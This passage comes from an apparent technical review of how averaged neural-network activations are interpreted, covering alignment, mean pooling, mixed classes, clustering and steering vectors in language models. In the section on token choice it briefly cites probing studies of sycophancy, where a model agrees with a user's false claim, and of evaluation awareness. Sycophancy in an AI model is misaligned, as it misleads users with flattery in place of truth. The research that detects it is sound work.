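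Alignment can also create a false peak. In 200 time steps of noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest value is typically about 2.7. Centering many such recordings on their largest values and averaging them gives a peak of about 2.7 in the middle and a flat line everywhere else, although the recordings have no feature in common. Subtracting the overall average removes this peak only if it is equally high in every class. This is a good reason to check an alignment against something that doesn't come from the network, as the TIMIT test did.

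### Sorting, pooling and registration

Other methods avoid the problem by discarding some information about position. Suppose a filter fires once in each of three recordings, each time at a different step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Recording 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Recording 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Average | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average, then sort | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
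| Sort, then average | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Krug's 2018 profiles correspond to the fifth row. Sorting after averaging makes two classes comparable even if one triggers the filter later, but it can't undo the smearing within a class, so the 9 is lost. Sorting each recording before averaging would have preserved it. Both methods sort each feature map separately, so the result doesn't show whether two filters fired at the same time or one after the other.

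Pooling reduces each recording to a single number per filter. The mean over the four steps is 2.25 in all three recordings, and shifts don't affect it as long as the event stays inside the frame. But a filter that stayed at 2.25 throughout would have the same mean, so mean pooling can't distinguish a short, strong response from a long, weak one. The maximum over the steps is 9, which preserves the height of the response, but a single stray spike can change it.

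Registration keeps information about position by aligning every image to a common coordinate system. In *Cluster Activation Mapping with Applications to Medical Imaging*, Ryan, Carlson and colleagues (2020) registered lung scans of 301 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. They built a template from a random tenth of the patients and warped every scan to fit it. A network then sorted the patients into two groups, and the researchers combined the network's feature maps into one map per patient, showing the regions that mattered for the sorting. The average map for the smaller group highlighted areas throughout the lungs, most strongly near the top. In the average map for the larger group, only the area where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs stood out.

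Ryan and colleagues call such group averages "nonsensical" for many other kinds of image. Photographs of dogs and cats have no common anatomy to line up, and the animal's position in the picture doesn't matter. Registration also discards differences in organ size and shape, which could be symptoms, and it aligns the lungs without aligning the diseased areas within them. Of three scans Ryan and colleagues picked at random from the smaller group, one had its main abnormalities low in the right lung, another near the center and the third near the top. An average map that highlights the whole lung can therefore come from patients who each have only one affected area.

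### Which token represents a text

A text of 50 tokens gives 50 activation vectors at each layer of a language model. The twelfth token of one text has no particular relation to the twelfth token of another, so averaging activations position by position would make little sense. Researchers instead either pick a token with the same role in every text, usually the last, which resembles alignment, or average over all the tokens of each text, which is called mean pooling.

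Most language models process text from left to right, so each token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text, an advantage that the end of a sound recording lacks. Current methods differ in which tokens they use. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) uses only the last token before the model begins its answer, while *SYNC* (2026) averages over the answer because it treats a persona as a property of the whole response.

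The main risk of mean pooling is dilution. If a feature is equally strong in m of a text's T tokens and absent from the rest, the mean keeps m/T of its strength. This matters a great deal in the data that Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They wanted to detect sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, meaning that the model agrees with a user's false claim. In one pair of replies, one reply places Bishkek in Germany, as the user did, and the other places it in Kyrgyzstan. The replies are 12 and 14 tokens long and differ only in the country, so averaging keeps less than a tenth of a difference confined to one token.

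Bajwa and Poesio scored each text by how far its activation lies along the difference between two class averages. They measured how often a random example of the behavior scores higher than a random counterexample, which would be half the time by chance. For sycophancy about arithmetic, the last token reached 0.879, and both mean-pooling methods did worse than all the others. For high-stakes conversations, mean pooling did better, reaching 0.737 compared with at most 0.687 for the last token. They suggest this is because the stakes depend on the whole conversation, which fits the results, although they tested only one model and three behaviors. They also excluded formatting tokens, which made up 53 percent of the tokens in the high-stakes training data and diluted the mean, so the result of mean pooling depends on which tokens a researcher includes.

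The gap is much smaller in text where the evidence isn't concentrated in a single word. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the two methods on three models, using true and false answers to questions and positive and negative restaurant and business reviews. With the last token, all scores on the same scale were above 0.95. Mean pooling lowered them by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and raised them by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, but the gains for sentiment were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Taking the maximum over tokens was worse in all six cases, by up to 0.10. But they computed the direction from last tokens and then applied it to every token, which puts the maximum at a disadvantage. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the maximum did best on two of three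 tasks.

The choice of tokens seems to matter more for steering. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) computed steering vectors for personal values from only the first, middle or final five tokens of each response. All three had much weaker effects than the average over the full response, and with Llama-3.1 some reduced the value they were meant to strengthen. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), which computed vectors that represent a language, also got better results with the mean. Nearly every token of a French sentence is evidence that it is French, but the last one is often a period.

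### Prompts and answers

Mean pooling works differently on text that a model reads than on text that it writes. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) prompted Qwen3-14B with 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They then measured whether captions with similar activations belonged to images that a separate vision model also represents as similar, with 1 being a perfect match. The mean over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than any single token. Prompt tokens reached only 0.184, and averaging them did not improve on the best ones near the end. Activations at early prompt tokens can't reflect the text that follows, so including them can dilute the mean.

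Averaging might raise the score simply by reducing noise. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by shuffling the captions and images, after which the advantage of the mean disappeared. This shows that averaging doesn't raise the score for unrelated data, but it doesn't exclude noise reduction, because averaging noisy copies of a real signal would also help only with the correct pairs. A different experiment is more convincing. When the model wrote about three different parts of the same image, a mixture of the three averages matched the image better than any one of them, which suggests that the averages contained different information.

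### Choosing the right token

"The last token" can also be a different kind of token in different texts. When *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) took activations at a fixed index, it often got padding or an end-of-text marker instead of the model's answer. The paper solved this by using the closing parenthesis of the multiple-choice answer in every text.

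Even tokens that are aligned the same way in every prompt can give very different results. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, such as expertise in some field or a fear of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the assistant's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. Each of the four has access to all the text before it. Vectors from the opening marker steered 61.3 percent of the concepts successfully, and vectors from the word "assistant" only 26.6 percent. For fears, the opening marker succeeded 74.5 percent of the time, and no other token exceeded 12.1 percent. For moods, the opening marker was the worst of the four, at 72.5 percent, while the closing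 marker reached 99 percent.

Lining up the same token in every prompt is therefore not enough if the model stores the concept at a different one. Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the token using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Half of their prompts began with an instruction that introduced the concept, and at each layer they chose the token with the most attention to this instruction. This raised the average to 78.2 percent. Like the use of gradients in the speech study, this approach finds the right position from the network's own computation. These figures come from a trained method for extracting the vectors, but choosing tokens by attention brought similar improvements with a plain difference of means.

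Another option is to learn how much weight to give each token. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), a learned weighted average did far better than a plain one at classifying stories. Bajwa and Poesio's learned average put 38 percent of its weight on the decisive word in one sycophantic reply. But learning the weights requires labeled examples, and the result is no longer a plain average over the text.

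*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each token from responses that show a behavior with the most similar token from responses that don't, then subtracts one activation from the other. This removes the need to choose a position. Ideally, the subtraction cancels the word's own meaning and leaves the effect of the context. But always choosing the most similar token favors pairs that differ little, so the subtraction may also cancel part of the behavior.

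## Classes that contain several kinds of member

Alignment can recover a shared feature that appears at different positions, but it can't help when the members have different features. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, give the example of "grocery store", one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Some of its photographs show a storefront from the parking lot and others show rows of apples, and shifting the images would not make one look like the other. A class average is informative only if the members share the features that characterise them, and members of some classes share far more of these features than members of others.

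### Shared features and overlapping resemblances

In some classes, nearly every member has the same few features. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo et al., 2017) ranks the neurons in an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet, an image network, by how well they distinguish strawberries from other classes. The highest-ranked neuron responds to red objects, the next two to dots and bumps, and the fourth to triangular natural shapes. A typical strawberry has all of these features, so the class average should describe it well. But unripe strawberries and black-and-white photographs of strawberries don't activate the neuron for red, and the network often misclassifies them.

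The members of a class can also vary a lot and still share a feature. The ImageNet photographs of bow ties all contain a tie, whether it is on a white background, one person, two people or a cat. In the "grocery store" class, it is hard to name any visible feature that the storefront and the apples share.

The members of many classes are linked by overlapping similarities rather than by a feature they all share. Philosophers call this family resemblance, after Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of games. For example, suppose a layer represents six features and a class has six kinds of member in equal numbers. The first kind has features 1 and 2, the second has 2 and 3, and so on to the sixth, which has 6 and 1. Each kind shares one feature with each of two others and none with the remaining three. If a feature has the value 10 where it is present and 0 elsewhere, the class average has all six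 features at 3.3, although each member has only two. The cosine similarity between any member and the average is 0.58.

More generally, if every member has k out of n equally strong features and each feature is equally common, the cosine similarity between a member and the average is √(k/n). When each member has three features out of four, the similarity is 0.87, and any two members share at least two features. An average can therefore describe a class quite well even if no feature occurs in every member, as long as the members' features overlap enough.

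### How a uniform minority dominates

In that example, all six kinds had the same influence on the average because they were equally common. Suppose instead that 40 of 100 members share one pattern and the other 60 are split evenly over six other patterns. All seven patterns have length 1, and they are unrelated, which means that the cosine similarity between any two of them is 0. The average is then 0.4 times the first pattern plus 0.1 times each of the others. Its length is √(0.4² + 6 · 0.1²) = √0.22 ≈ 0.47, which gives these similarities:

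cosine with the first pattern: 0.4 / 0.47 = 0.85

cosine with each other pattern: 0.1 / 0.47 = 0.21

A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the class has the first pattern and be wrong about most of its members. For those 60 members, the average is a worse guess than the zero vector, because their squared distance is 1.02 from the average and 1 from the zero vector.

A pattern shared by a minority of a class can dominate the average because identical patterns add up along a single direction, while unrelated patterns spread over many. A pattern found in a share p of the members contributes p² to the squared length of the average. If 40 percent of the members share a pattern and the squared length is 0.22, that pattern contributes 0.16, or 73 percent. The minority's influence grows as the rest of the class becomes more varied.

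| Class of 100 members | Cosine with the shared pattern | Cosine with each other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 40 share a pattern, 60 are split over six others | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 40 share a pattern, 60 are all different | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 10 share a pattern, 90 are all different | 0.73 | 0.07 |

In the last row, a tenth of the class is enough to determine most of what the average looks like.

The Magdeburg group found an effect of this kind in speech. English speakers pronounce the letter "a" in several ways, including the vowels of "cat" and "father", which phoneticians write as "ae" and "aa". Both vowels have a band of raised intensity near 700 hertz, but the second band is near 1,900 hertz for "ae" and near 1,200 for "aa". In *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*, the input-layer profile of the letter "a" resembled that of "ae" more than that of "aa". The group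 concluded that "ae" was the more frequent pronunciation and dominated the average.

However, they inferred this frequency from the profile itself, which can't show whether a pronunciation dominates because it is common or because it varies little between recordings. If "ae" varied less than the other pronunciations, it could have dominated without being the most common. They acknowledge this and warn that the problem mainly affects unbalanced classes, in which some members are more alike than the rest. This is why they averaged over single phonemes.

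A researcher who averages over narrow classes can still study broad ones. The group computed a profile for each phoneme and then clustered the profiles to see which broad classes emerged. In the fifth layer of a network that predicts letters, one cluster contained the nasal sounds, another contained *s*, *z*, *sh* and *zh*, and a third contained *k*, *p*, *b* and *g*. The vowels fell into several clusters, so a single average over all vowels would have mixed sounds that this layer represents differently. The letter profiles in the same layer made less sense. Only "j" stood apart, and "r" was most similar to "a", "o" and "u".

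### Broad groups in image networks

Alsallakh and colleagues didn't rely on class averages alone to find the neurons that characterise a group. Their tool, Blocks, displays the average response of each neuron to each ImageNet class. To rank the neurons for a group of classes, such as wheeled vehicles, it goes back to the individual images and computes

R = lower quartile of the responses to members / upper quartile of the responses to non-members

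Three-quarters of the members have activations above the members' lower quartile, and only a quarter of the non-members have activations above the non-members' upper quartile. So if R is above 1, at least three-quarters of the members activate the neuron more strongly than at least three-quarters of the non-members do.

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 4 for every vehicle, and another has an activation of 10 for 40 percent of vehicles and 0 for the rest. Both average 4 over the class. If the upper quartile for other images is 1, then R is 4 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, because fewer than three-quarters of the vehicles activate the second. R is insensitive to exceptions, though. A quarter of the members can lack the feature without lowering R to 0, and a strong response to fewer than a quarter of the non-members doesn't affect their upper quartile. In GoogLeNet, some neurons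 that respond to wheeled vehicles also respond strongly to mammals, apparently because they detect a pose common to both groups.

With this measure, Alsallakh and colleagues found neurons in a later layer that respond specifically to wheeled vehicles, but none in an early layer. For some groups, including "devices", they found no neuron whose response clearly differed between members and non-members. They conclude that devices vary too much to share features, and that the network has learned separate features for each kind of device.

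That conclusion may be too strong, because the measure is calculated for one neuron at a time. A weighted sum of many neurons can separate a group even if no single neuron does. The paper contains evidence that networks represent very broad groups. In more than 98 percent of their mistakes, several trained networks confused one natural object with another or one artifact with another. Classifiers trained on weighted sums of an early layer's activations also separated the broadest groups almost as well as the output layer did. An average over all devices could therefore differ from other averages in a useful direction, even if it does not describe individual devices such as telephones or scales.

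Narrow classes can be mixed too. Alsallakh and colleagues computed the correlation between the network's responses to each pair of mushroom photographs, then placed similar photographs next to each other. The photographs fell into separate groups, one of which consisted of red mushrooms. Whole and cut apples differ in a similar way. Photographs from different groups activate different neurons in the middle of the network but can activate the same output neuron, because the final layers combine many features. A class can therefore be mixed in one layer and nearly uniform in a later one.

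In the output layer of the speech network that predicts letters, the letter profiles formed sensible clusters, including one with all the vowel letters, but the phoneme clusters no longer matched any phonetic category. The network's task is to map different pronunciations to the same letter, so "a" is probably a more uniform class at the output than in the fifth layer. The right classes to average over therefore depend on the layer as well as the question.

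### Profiles close to the overall average

The average of a mixed class can also resemble the average of the whole dataset. Krug and colleagues came across a possible example in 2022, when they studied how the image network VGG16 represents faces. They averaged its activations over each of the seven "race" categories of FairFace, a collection of labeled photographs, and drew each result as a coloured map. For comparison, they did the same for seven groups of randomly chosen photographs. The labeled categories were clearly easier to tell apart than the random groups, and "Latino-Hispanic" was the only one whose map could be mistaken for a random group's.

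A large random group has an average close to the overall average, so its profile is close to zero. If the "Latino-Hispanic" profile is also close to zero, it could have two very different explanations. Suppose all members of one class are at (10, 0) and all members of another, equally large class are at (0, 10). The table adds two more classes.

| Class | Members | Class average | Profile | Within-class variance |
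|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Half at (10, 0), half at (0, 10) | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | 50 |
| Middle | All at (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 |

No member of the mixed class is near the class average, while every member of the middle class is exactly equal to its class average. The two classes have identical profiles, and including either one in the overall average would leave it at (5, 5), but their within-class variances differ.

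In 2025, Krug and Stober returned to FairFace with three networks and smaller groups. They combined seven race categories, nine age bands and two genders into 126 groups, such as white women in their twenties. They also computed profiles for larger groups, such as everyone in one age band, but always subtracted a baseline computed from the 126 small groups. They reasoned that the small groups vary less internally and so give more realistic expected activations.

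Their own formula, however, counts every photograph once, so sorting the same photographs into different groups doesn't change the baseline. The cap of 640 photographs per group does change it, by reducing the influence of the most common faces. Before the cap, there were 25,598 photographs of people in their twenties and 842 of people over 70. The smaller variance of the 126 groups is a good reason to trust their profiles, but not a reason to trust their baseline.

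Krug and Stober also trained linear classifiers to identify a face's group from its activations. The classifier for the ninth layer they examined in the network InceptionV3 often mislabeled faces as "Latino-Hispanic". Five of the ten most frequent kinds of error were mislabeling faces as Latino-Hispanic men in their forties. Krug and Stober hypothesize that the Latino-Hispanic category is roughly the average of several similar groups. They offer a similar explanation for the age band, because the profiles of men aged 20 to 59 looked much alike.

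Errors could in principle help distinguish a mixed class from a uniform class in the middle. Suppose a classifier assigns each face to the nearest class average. Members of a mixed class are far from their own average and close to those of other classes, so many would get the wrong label. Members of a uniform class in the middle would get the right label, but faces from other classes that deviate towards the center would be mislabeled as members of it. The errors in InceptionV3 fit a class in the middle. In ResNet50, the classifier mostly made the opposite error, labeling Latino-Hispanic faces as white, Indian or Middle Eastern, as it might with a mixed class.

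The evidence is thin, though. The classifiers trained on at most 115 photographs per group, and the reported errors come from those same photographs. An error rate of 4.35 percent represents five faces, and each of the five frequent errors for Latino-Hispanic groups in ResNet50 represents four. The classifiers also learned their own boundaries, so they may not assign each face to the group with the nearest average. The most common wrong label differs between networks, and in VGG16 it was Indian men over 70. Neither FairFace study compares the spread of activations within the race categories, which would be the most direct test.

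### Splitting a class

If a class is mixed, a researcher can split it and average each part separately. Sometimes labels for the parts already exist, as they did for the phonemes. Otherwise the researcher has to find the parts by clustering, which groups items by similarity.

*Overcoming Selective Ensemble Averaging* (Lange, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2000) examines the averaging of brain responses. A volunteer watched the digits 3 and 5 appear on a screen and pressed a button at every 5. A fifth of the digits were 5s. Researchers normally average the responses to each digit separately, and expect the 5s to produce a P300, a positive wave about 300 milliseconds after the digit appears. Averaging in this way assumes that the brain responds the same way each time the same digit appears.

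To avoid that assumption, Lange and colleagues gave 80 responses, half of them to each digit, to a small neural network without labels. The network's output neurons compete for each recording, and only the neuron with the strongest response learns from it:

change in weights = η · (recording − weights)

Here η is a small step size. The changes cancel out when a neuron's weights equal the average of all the recordings it wins, so each neuron's weights settle close to the average of a group that nobody defined in advance.

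The two resulting patterns resembled the usual averages for 3 and 5, with slight differences. To find out why they differed, Lange and colleagues ran the network on each digit separately. The responses to 5 split into three patterns with successively later peaks, which agreed with their earlier finding that the wave comes later when people react more slowly. One pattern among the responses to 3 had a wave like the one for 5, so at least some of these trials seem to have produced a P300 as well, which an average over all the 3s would hide.

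These results come from one volunteer and 80 responses. In simulations, the method became much less reliable when the noise had more than ten times the power of the signal. The three patterns for 5 may be parts of a continuous range of delays rather than three kinds of response. In that case, aligning the responses would work better than splitting them.

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) clustered the activations of InceptionV1, an image network also called GoogLeNet. They ran 300,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and took the activation vector at one random position in each photograph. They sorted the vectors by length into 70 overlapping ranges and clustered the vectors within each range. In the resulting graph, each point is a cluster, and a line connects two clusters that share vectors. Finally, they averaged the vectors in each cluster and generated an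 image that would produce activations similar to the average.

The clusters often mix vectors from different ImageNet classes. One cluster contained 381 vectors, and its three main classes were rugby balls, Indian elephants and wigs. Two chains of clusters branched off from it, one with the legs of dogs and horses and the other with human faces. The combination makes sense because the photographs of rugby players and elephants show both legs and faces, and the photographs of wigs show faces. At this layer, the clustering seems to depend more on what a patch of the photograph contains than on the label of the whole photograph.

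Clustering didn't always produce uniform groups. A cluster of 398 vectors included both birds and dogs, and the image generated from its average combined the left profile of a bird's face with the right profile of a dog's. Another cluster included foxes, Siamese cats and hogs, and its image was a mixture of colours and textures that Rathore and colleagues couldn't attribute to any part of an animal. Sorting by length first can also put two vectors that point in the same direction into different clusters, just because one patch activates the network more strongly.

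Nguyen and colleagues used clustering to improve feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Without clustering, the image for "bell pepper" tends to mix parts of red, green and yellow peppers. To avoid this, they computed 4,096 activations in a late layer for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in a class. They reduced the activations to 50 dimensions and then to two, and divided the photographs into ten clusters. They then averaged the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's center, and used each blurry average as the starting point for generating an image.

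This produced separate pictures of a single red pepper, a group of red peppers, and yellow peppers. For "movie theater", it produced pictures of the rows of seats inside and the facade outside. Some pictures generated for "grocery store" looked so much like fruit that the network classified them as "custard apple" or "fig". Parts of a mixed class can be closer to another class than to the rest of their own.

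*Feature Visualization* describes an earlier attempt by Wei and colleagues, who clustered activations from the whole training set and generated an image for each cluster center. According to Nguyen and colleagues, that method showed only two kinds of image per output neuron.

A researcher can also cluster explanations of a model's decisions. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses heatmaps that divide the model's output score among the pixels of a photograph. In photographs of ships, the important pixels may be on the sails, the bow or the wheelhouse. The average of these heatmaps highlights only the center of the photograph, where ships usually are, and does not show which part of the ship matters.

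Lapuschkin and colleagues' method, spectral relevance analysis, clusters the heatmaps before anyone interprets them. They applied it to an older type of image classifier that recognized horses well, and found four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on a horse and rider; in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment; and in the remaining two, on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. To confirm this, they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, and the classifier's output changed from car to horse.

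The source tag formed two clusters because some photographs were upright and others were wide, which put the tag at different positions in the frame. The classifier presumably used the tag in the same way in both. Splitting and alignment are therefore connected, because clustering can separate members into two kinds when they differ only in the position of a shared feature.

### How many parts

Splitting a class requires a decision about the number of parts, and the methods make it in different ways.

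| Method | What it clusters | What determines the number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues | Brain responses | The number of output neurons sets the maximum |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Activations for photographs of one class | The researcher chooses it, here ten |
| Alsallakh and colleagues | Correlations between responses to photographs | The researcher judges the visible blocks |
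| Rathore and colleagues | Activations for photographs of all classes | It results from several other settings |
| Lapuschkin and colleagues | Heatmaps for one class | Gaps between eigenvalues suggest it |

Nguyen and colleagues used k-means, which places k centers among the points and assigns each point to the nearest center. It then moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the assignment and the move until nothing changes. The method divides any large enough set of points into k parts, even if the set has no subgroups. With k set to ten, three of the parts for bell peppers consisted of green peppers and differed mainly in whether the photograph showed them on the plant, on a cutting board or against a dark background.

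Rathore and colleagues used DBSCAN, which joins points in dense regions and leaves out isolated points. Instead of setting the number of clusters, the researcher chooses a distance within which two points count as neighbors and a minimum number of neighbors. Increasing the distance merges clusters, and decreasing it breaks them up. Rathore and colleagues used a distance of 1,000 and a minimum of five neighbors in one version. In a second version, they chose the distance separately for each layer, which gave values from 260 to 1,750. They combined each version with three amounts of overlap between the ranges and published the six resulting graphs for each layer. The number of clusters therefore still depends partly on the researcher's choices.

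Spectral clustering, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used, comes closest to determining the number of groups from the data. It treats the items as a network with strong links between similar ones, and computes a list of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the links. If the items form four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. If a few weak links connect the groups, the four smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is noticeably larger, so a large gap after the fourth suggests four groups. For photographs of aeroplanes, large gaps led Lapuschkin and colleagues to a strategy they had missed when inspecting heatmaps by hand. A neural network was recognizing aeroplanes partly from the plain blue padding that the researchers had added to make the photographs square. When the groups blend into each other, however, the eigenvalues rise gradually and the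 gap is hard to find.

### What splitting costs

Smaller groups give less precise averages. If a class has n members and within-class variance W, the expected squared distance between a new member and the estimated average is W · (1 + 1/n). If the class is split into k equal parts, each with variance w, and the new member is assigned to the right part, the expected squared distance to that part's average is w · (1 + k/n). Splitting therefore reduces this distance only if w is less than W · (n + 1)/(n + k).

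Splitting a FairFace group at the cap of 640 photographs into three parts is worthwhile if it reduces the variance by more than about 0.3 percent. For the smallest group, with 22 photographs, the reduction has to exceed 8 percent, and each part has only about seven photographs. Splitting by labels also leaves fewer photographs to average in each group. Combining age with race and gender divided the 842 photographs of people over 70 into 14 groups, with 60 per group on average.

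Splitting a class can reduce variance even when the parts aren't distinct kinds of member. Suppose the members of a class form a single bell curve along some direction, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Splitting the class at the mean produces two halves with averages of −0.8 and +0.8, and the variance along that direction within each half is 64 percent lower than in the whole class. But most members are near the boundary between the halves, so the two averages don't represent distinct kinds of member.

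Chance differences between small samples add to the problem. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, the averages of two random halves of a 22-member class would typically be 2.7 apart. A clustering algorithm splits the members to separate them as well as possible, so the averages of its groups will tend to be even further apart.

Nguyen and colleagues limited the blur within each part by averaging only the 15 photographs nearest its center, which worked better than averaging 50, 100 or 200. This suited their purpose of generating clear examples, but about 1,150 of the 1,300 photographs are not in any of the averages, so the averages would not describe the class as a whole.

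The clusters found can also depend on the settings. The Magdeburg group clustered their class profiles with four different distance thresholds, and for letters the quality of the clusters depended strongly on the threshold. They recommend trying several settings, despite the extra computing time. A high score for cluster quality can also be misleading. Letters formed better-separated clusters than phonemes in most layers, but the group suspects that in the fifth layer this was only because the profile of "j" was so different from the rest. The network predicted "j" for only 160 of about 330,000 frames.

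Clusters can also change from one layer to the next. Between the fourth and fifth layers of the letter-predicting network, the number of clusters stayed the same, but 35.4 percent of phoneme pairs either started or stopped sharing a cluster. A researcher who splits a class by its activations in one layer can't assume the same parts exist in another.

Labels such as phonemes stay the same across layers and repeated runs, which makes the resulting averages easier to compare. But labels can only separate kinds of member that someone has marked. The source tag on the horse photographs had no label, and it had gone unnoticed in a collection of 9,963 images that many researchers used to test classifiers.

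## Differences between class means in language models

Researchers who study language models often use the difference between two class means rather than either mean alone. When they use the difference between mean activations on text with and without a behaviour as a steering vector, the behaviour usually becomes more likely on average, but it becomes less likely on some prompts.

### Making a vector from pairs of answers

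A common recipe, contrastive activation addition, uses multiple-choice questions. In an example from a master's thesis by Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The behaviour is a preference for the immediate reward. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of "10 dollars right now", and the other ends with the letter of the delayed reward. The researcher runs both copies through the model, records the activation vector at the answer letter in one layer, and subtracts the second from the first. Much of what the question itself contributes is the same in both copies and drops out. Averaging over N questions gives the steering vector:

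s = (1/N) · Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, and yᵢ⁻ is the other answer. An average of differences equals the difference of the averages, so s equals μ⁺ − μ⁻, the average over the answers that show the behaviour minus the average over the other answers. Pairing the answers differently would change the individual differences but not the vector. To steer the model, the researcher adds λ · s to the activations in the same layer while the model generates text, where λ sets the strength.

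Matched counterexamples aren't always available. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute: subtracting the average over the whole dataset. The result is the same as a neuron activation profile. If a share p of the data shows the behaviour, the profile equals (1 − p) · (μ⁺ − μ⁻), so it points in the same direction as the steering vector but is shorter.

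### Opposing differences cancel

The two copies of the prompt differ in the letter as well as the behaviour. If "B" always marked the impatient answer, the vector would partly encode "B rather than A". Researchers therefore randomize which letter marks the behaviour.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the letter changes the first by 4, and the behaviour changes the second by 1. Half the differences are then (4, 1) and the other half are (−4, 1). Each has length of about 4.1, but their mean is (0, 1), with length 1. This cancellation is useful because it removes the letter and keeps the behaviour. But if the first neuron had represented a part of the behaviour that takes opposite forms in different questions, averaging would have cancelled that part too, and the vector would have lost some of what it was meant to capture.

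For differences scaled to length 1, a short formula gives the length of the mean m. Its squared length is the average of all N² dot products between the vectors. N of these are a vector's product with itself, which is 1, and the rest average to c, the mean cosine similarity between pairs:

|m|² = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) · c

For example, 250 unit vectors with an average pairwise cosine of 0.25 have a mean of length √(0.004 + 0.249) ≈ 0.50. This length is also the average cosine between the vectors and their mean, so a typical vector is about 60 degrees from the mean.

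The 1/N term matters when there are few vectors, because each is then a sizeable part of its own mean. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) averages five vectors that steer a model from five related words towards one word, such as "bank". Their pairwise cosines are around 0.3 to 0.4. At 0.35, five unit vectors have an average cosine of 0.69 with their mean. This overstates how closely they agree, because even five unrelated vectors would average 0.45, compared with 0.06 for 250 unrelated vectors.

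### Steering that works on average

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence that averages can hide failures in steering. They tested steering vectors in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them made up of model-written questions about a personality trait, an opinion or a goal. They measured a model's tendency towards a behaviour as the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They applied each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the results. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive when the vector works as intended.

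Some datasets had a high typical slope, but every dataset included inputs with a negative slope. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the inputs. The slopes for datasets that were hard to steer often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

The answer letters explain part of this variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced them in the training data, yet some datasets were easier to steer when "B" marked the answer showing the behaviour, and others when "A" did. The same happened with "Yes" and "No". These two factors explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

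Two clusters are a natural result if a steering vector pushes towards the behaviour but also carries a leftover push towards one answer letter. The two effects add up in prompts where that letter shows the behaviour and oppose each other in the rest. A vector can only push towards the behaviour itself if later layers combine it with the options listed in the prompt. If everything after the steered layer were linear, a constant vector would change the logit of "B" relative to "A" by the same amount in every prompt, which would help whenever "B" showed the behaviour and do equal harm whenever "A" did.

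Steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model, since the two models tended to be steerable on the same datasets. Tan and colleagues suggest that the less steerable datasets may be too small or of poor quality, that the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or that one label may cover several behaviours, so that the set of differences is mixed in the same way a class can be.

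They also computed vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts with an added instruction for or against the behaviour. The vectors still tended to work where they had worked before, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

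### Directional agreement and separation

Braun asked what distinguishes the steerable datasets, using 36 datasets of the same kind and Llama 2-7B-Chat. He computed each vector at layer 13 of 32 from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions. For each dataset, he recorded the average change in the logit difference, the share of questions on which the logit difference fell, and the dataset's rank by Tan and colleagues' slope. The logit difference fell, which is the wrong way, on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

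Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. It had a statistically significant rank correlation with all three measures of success. Datasets with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer reversals.

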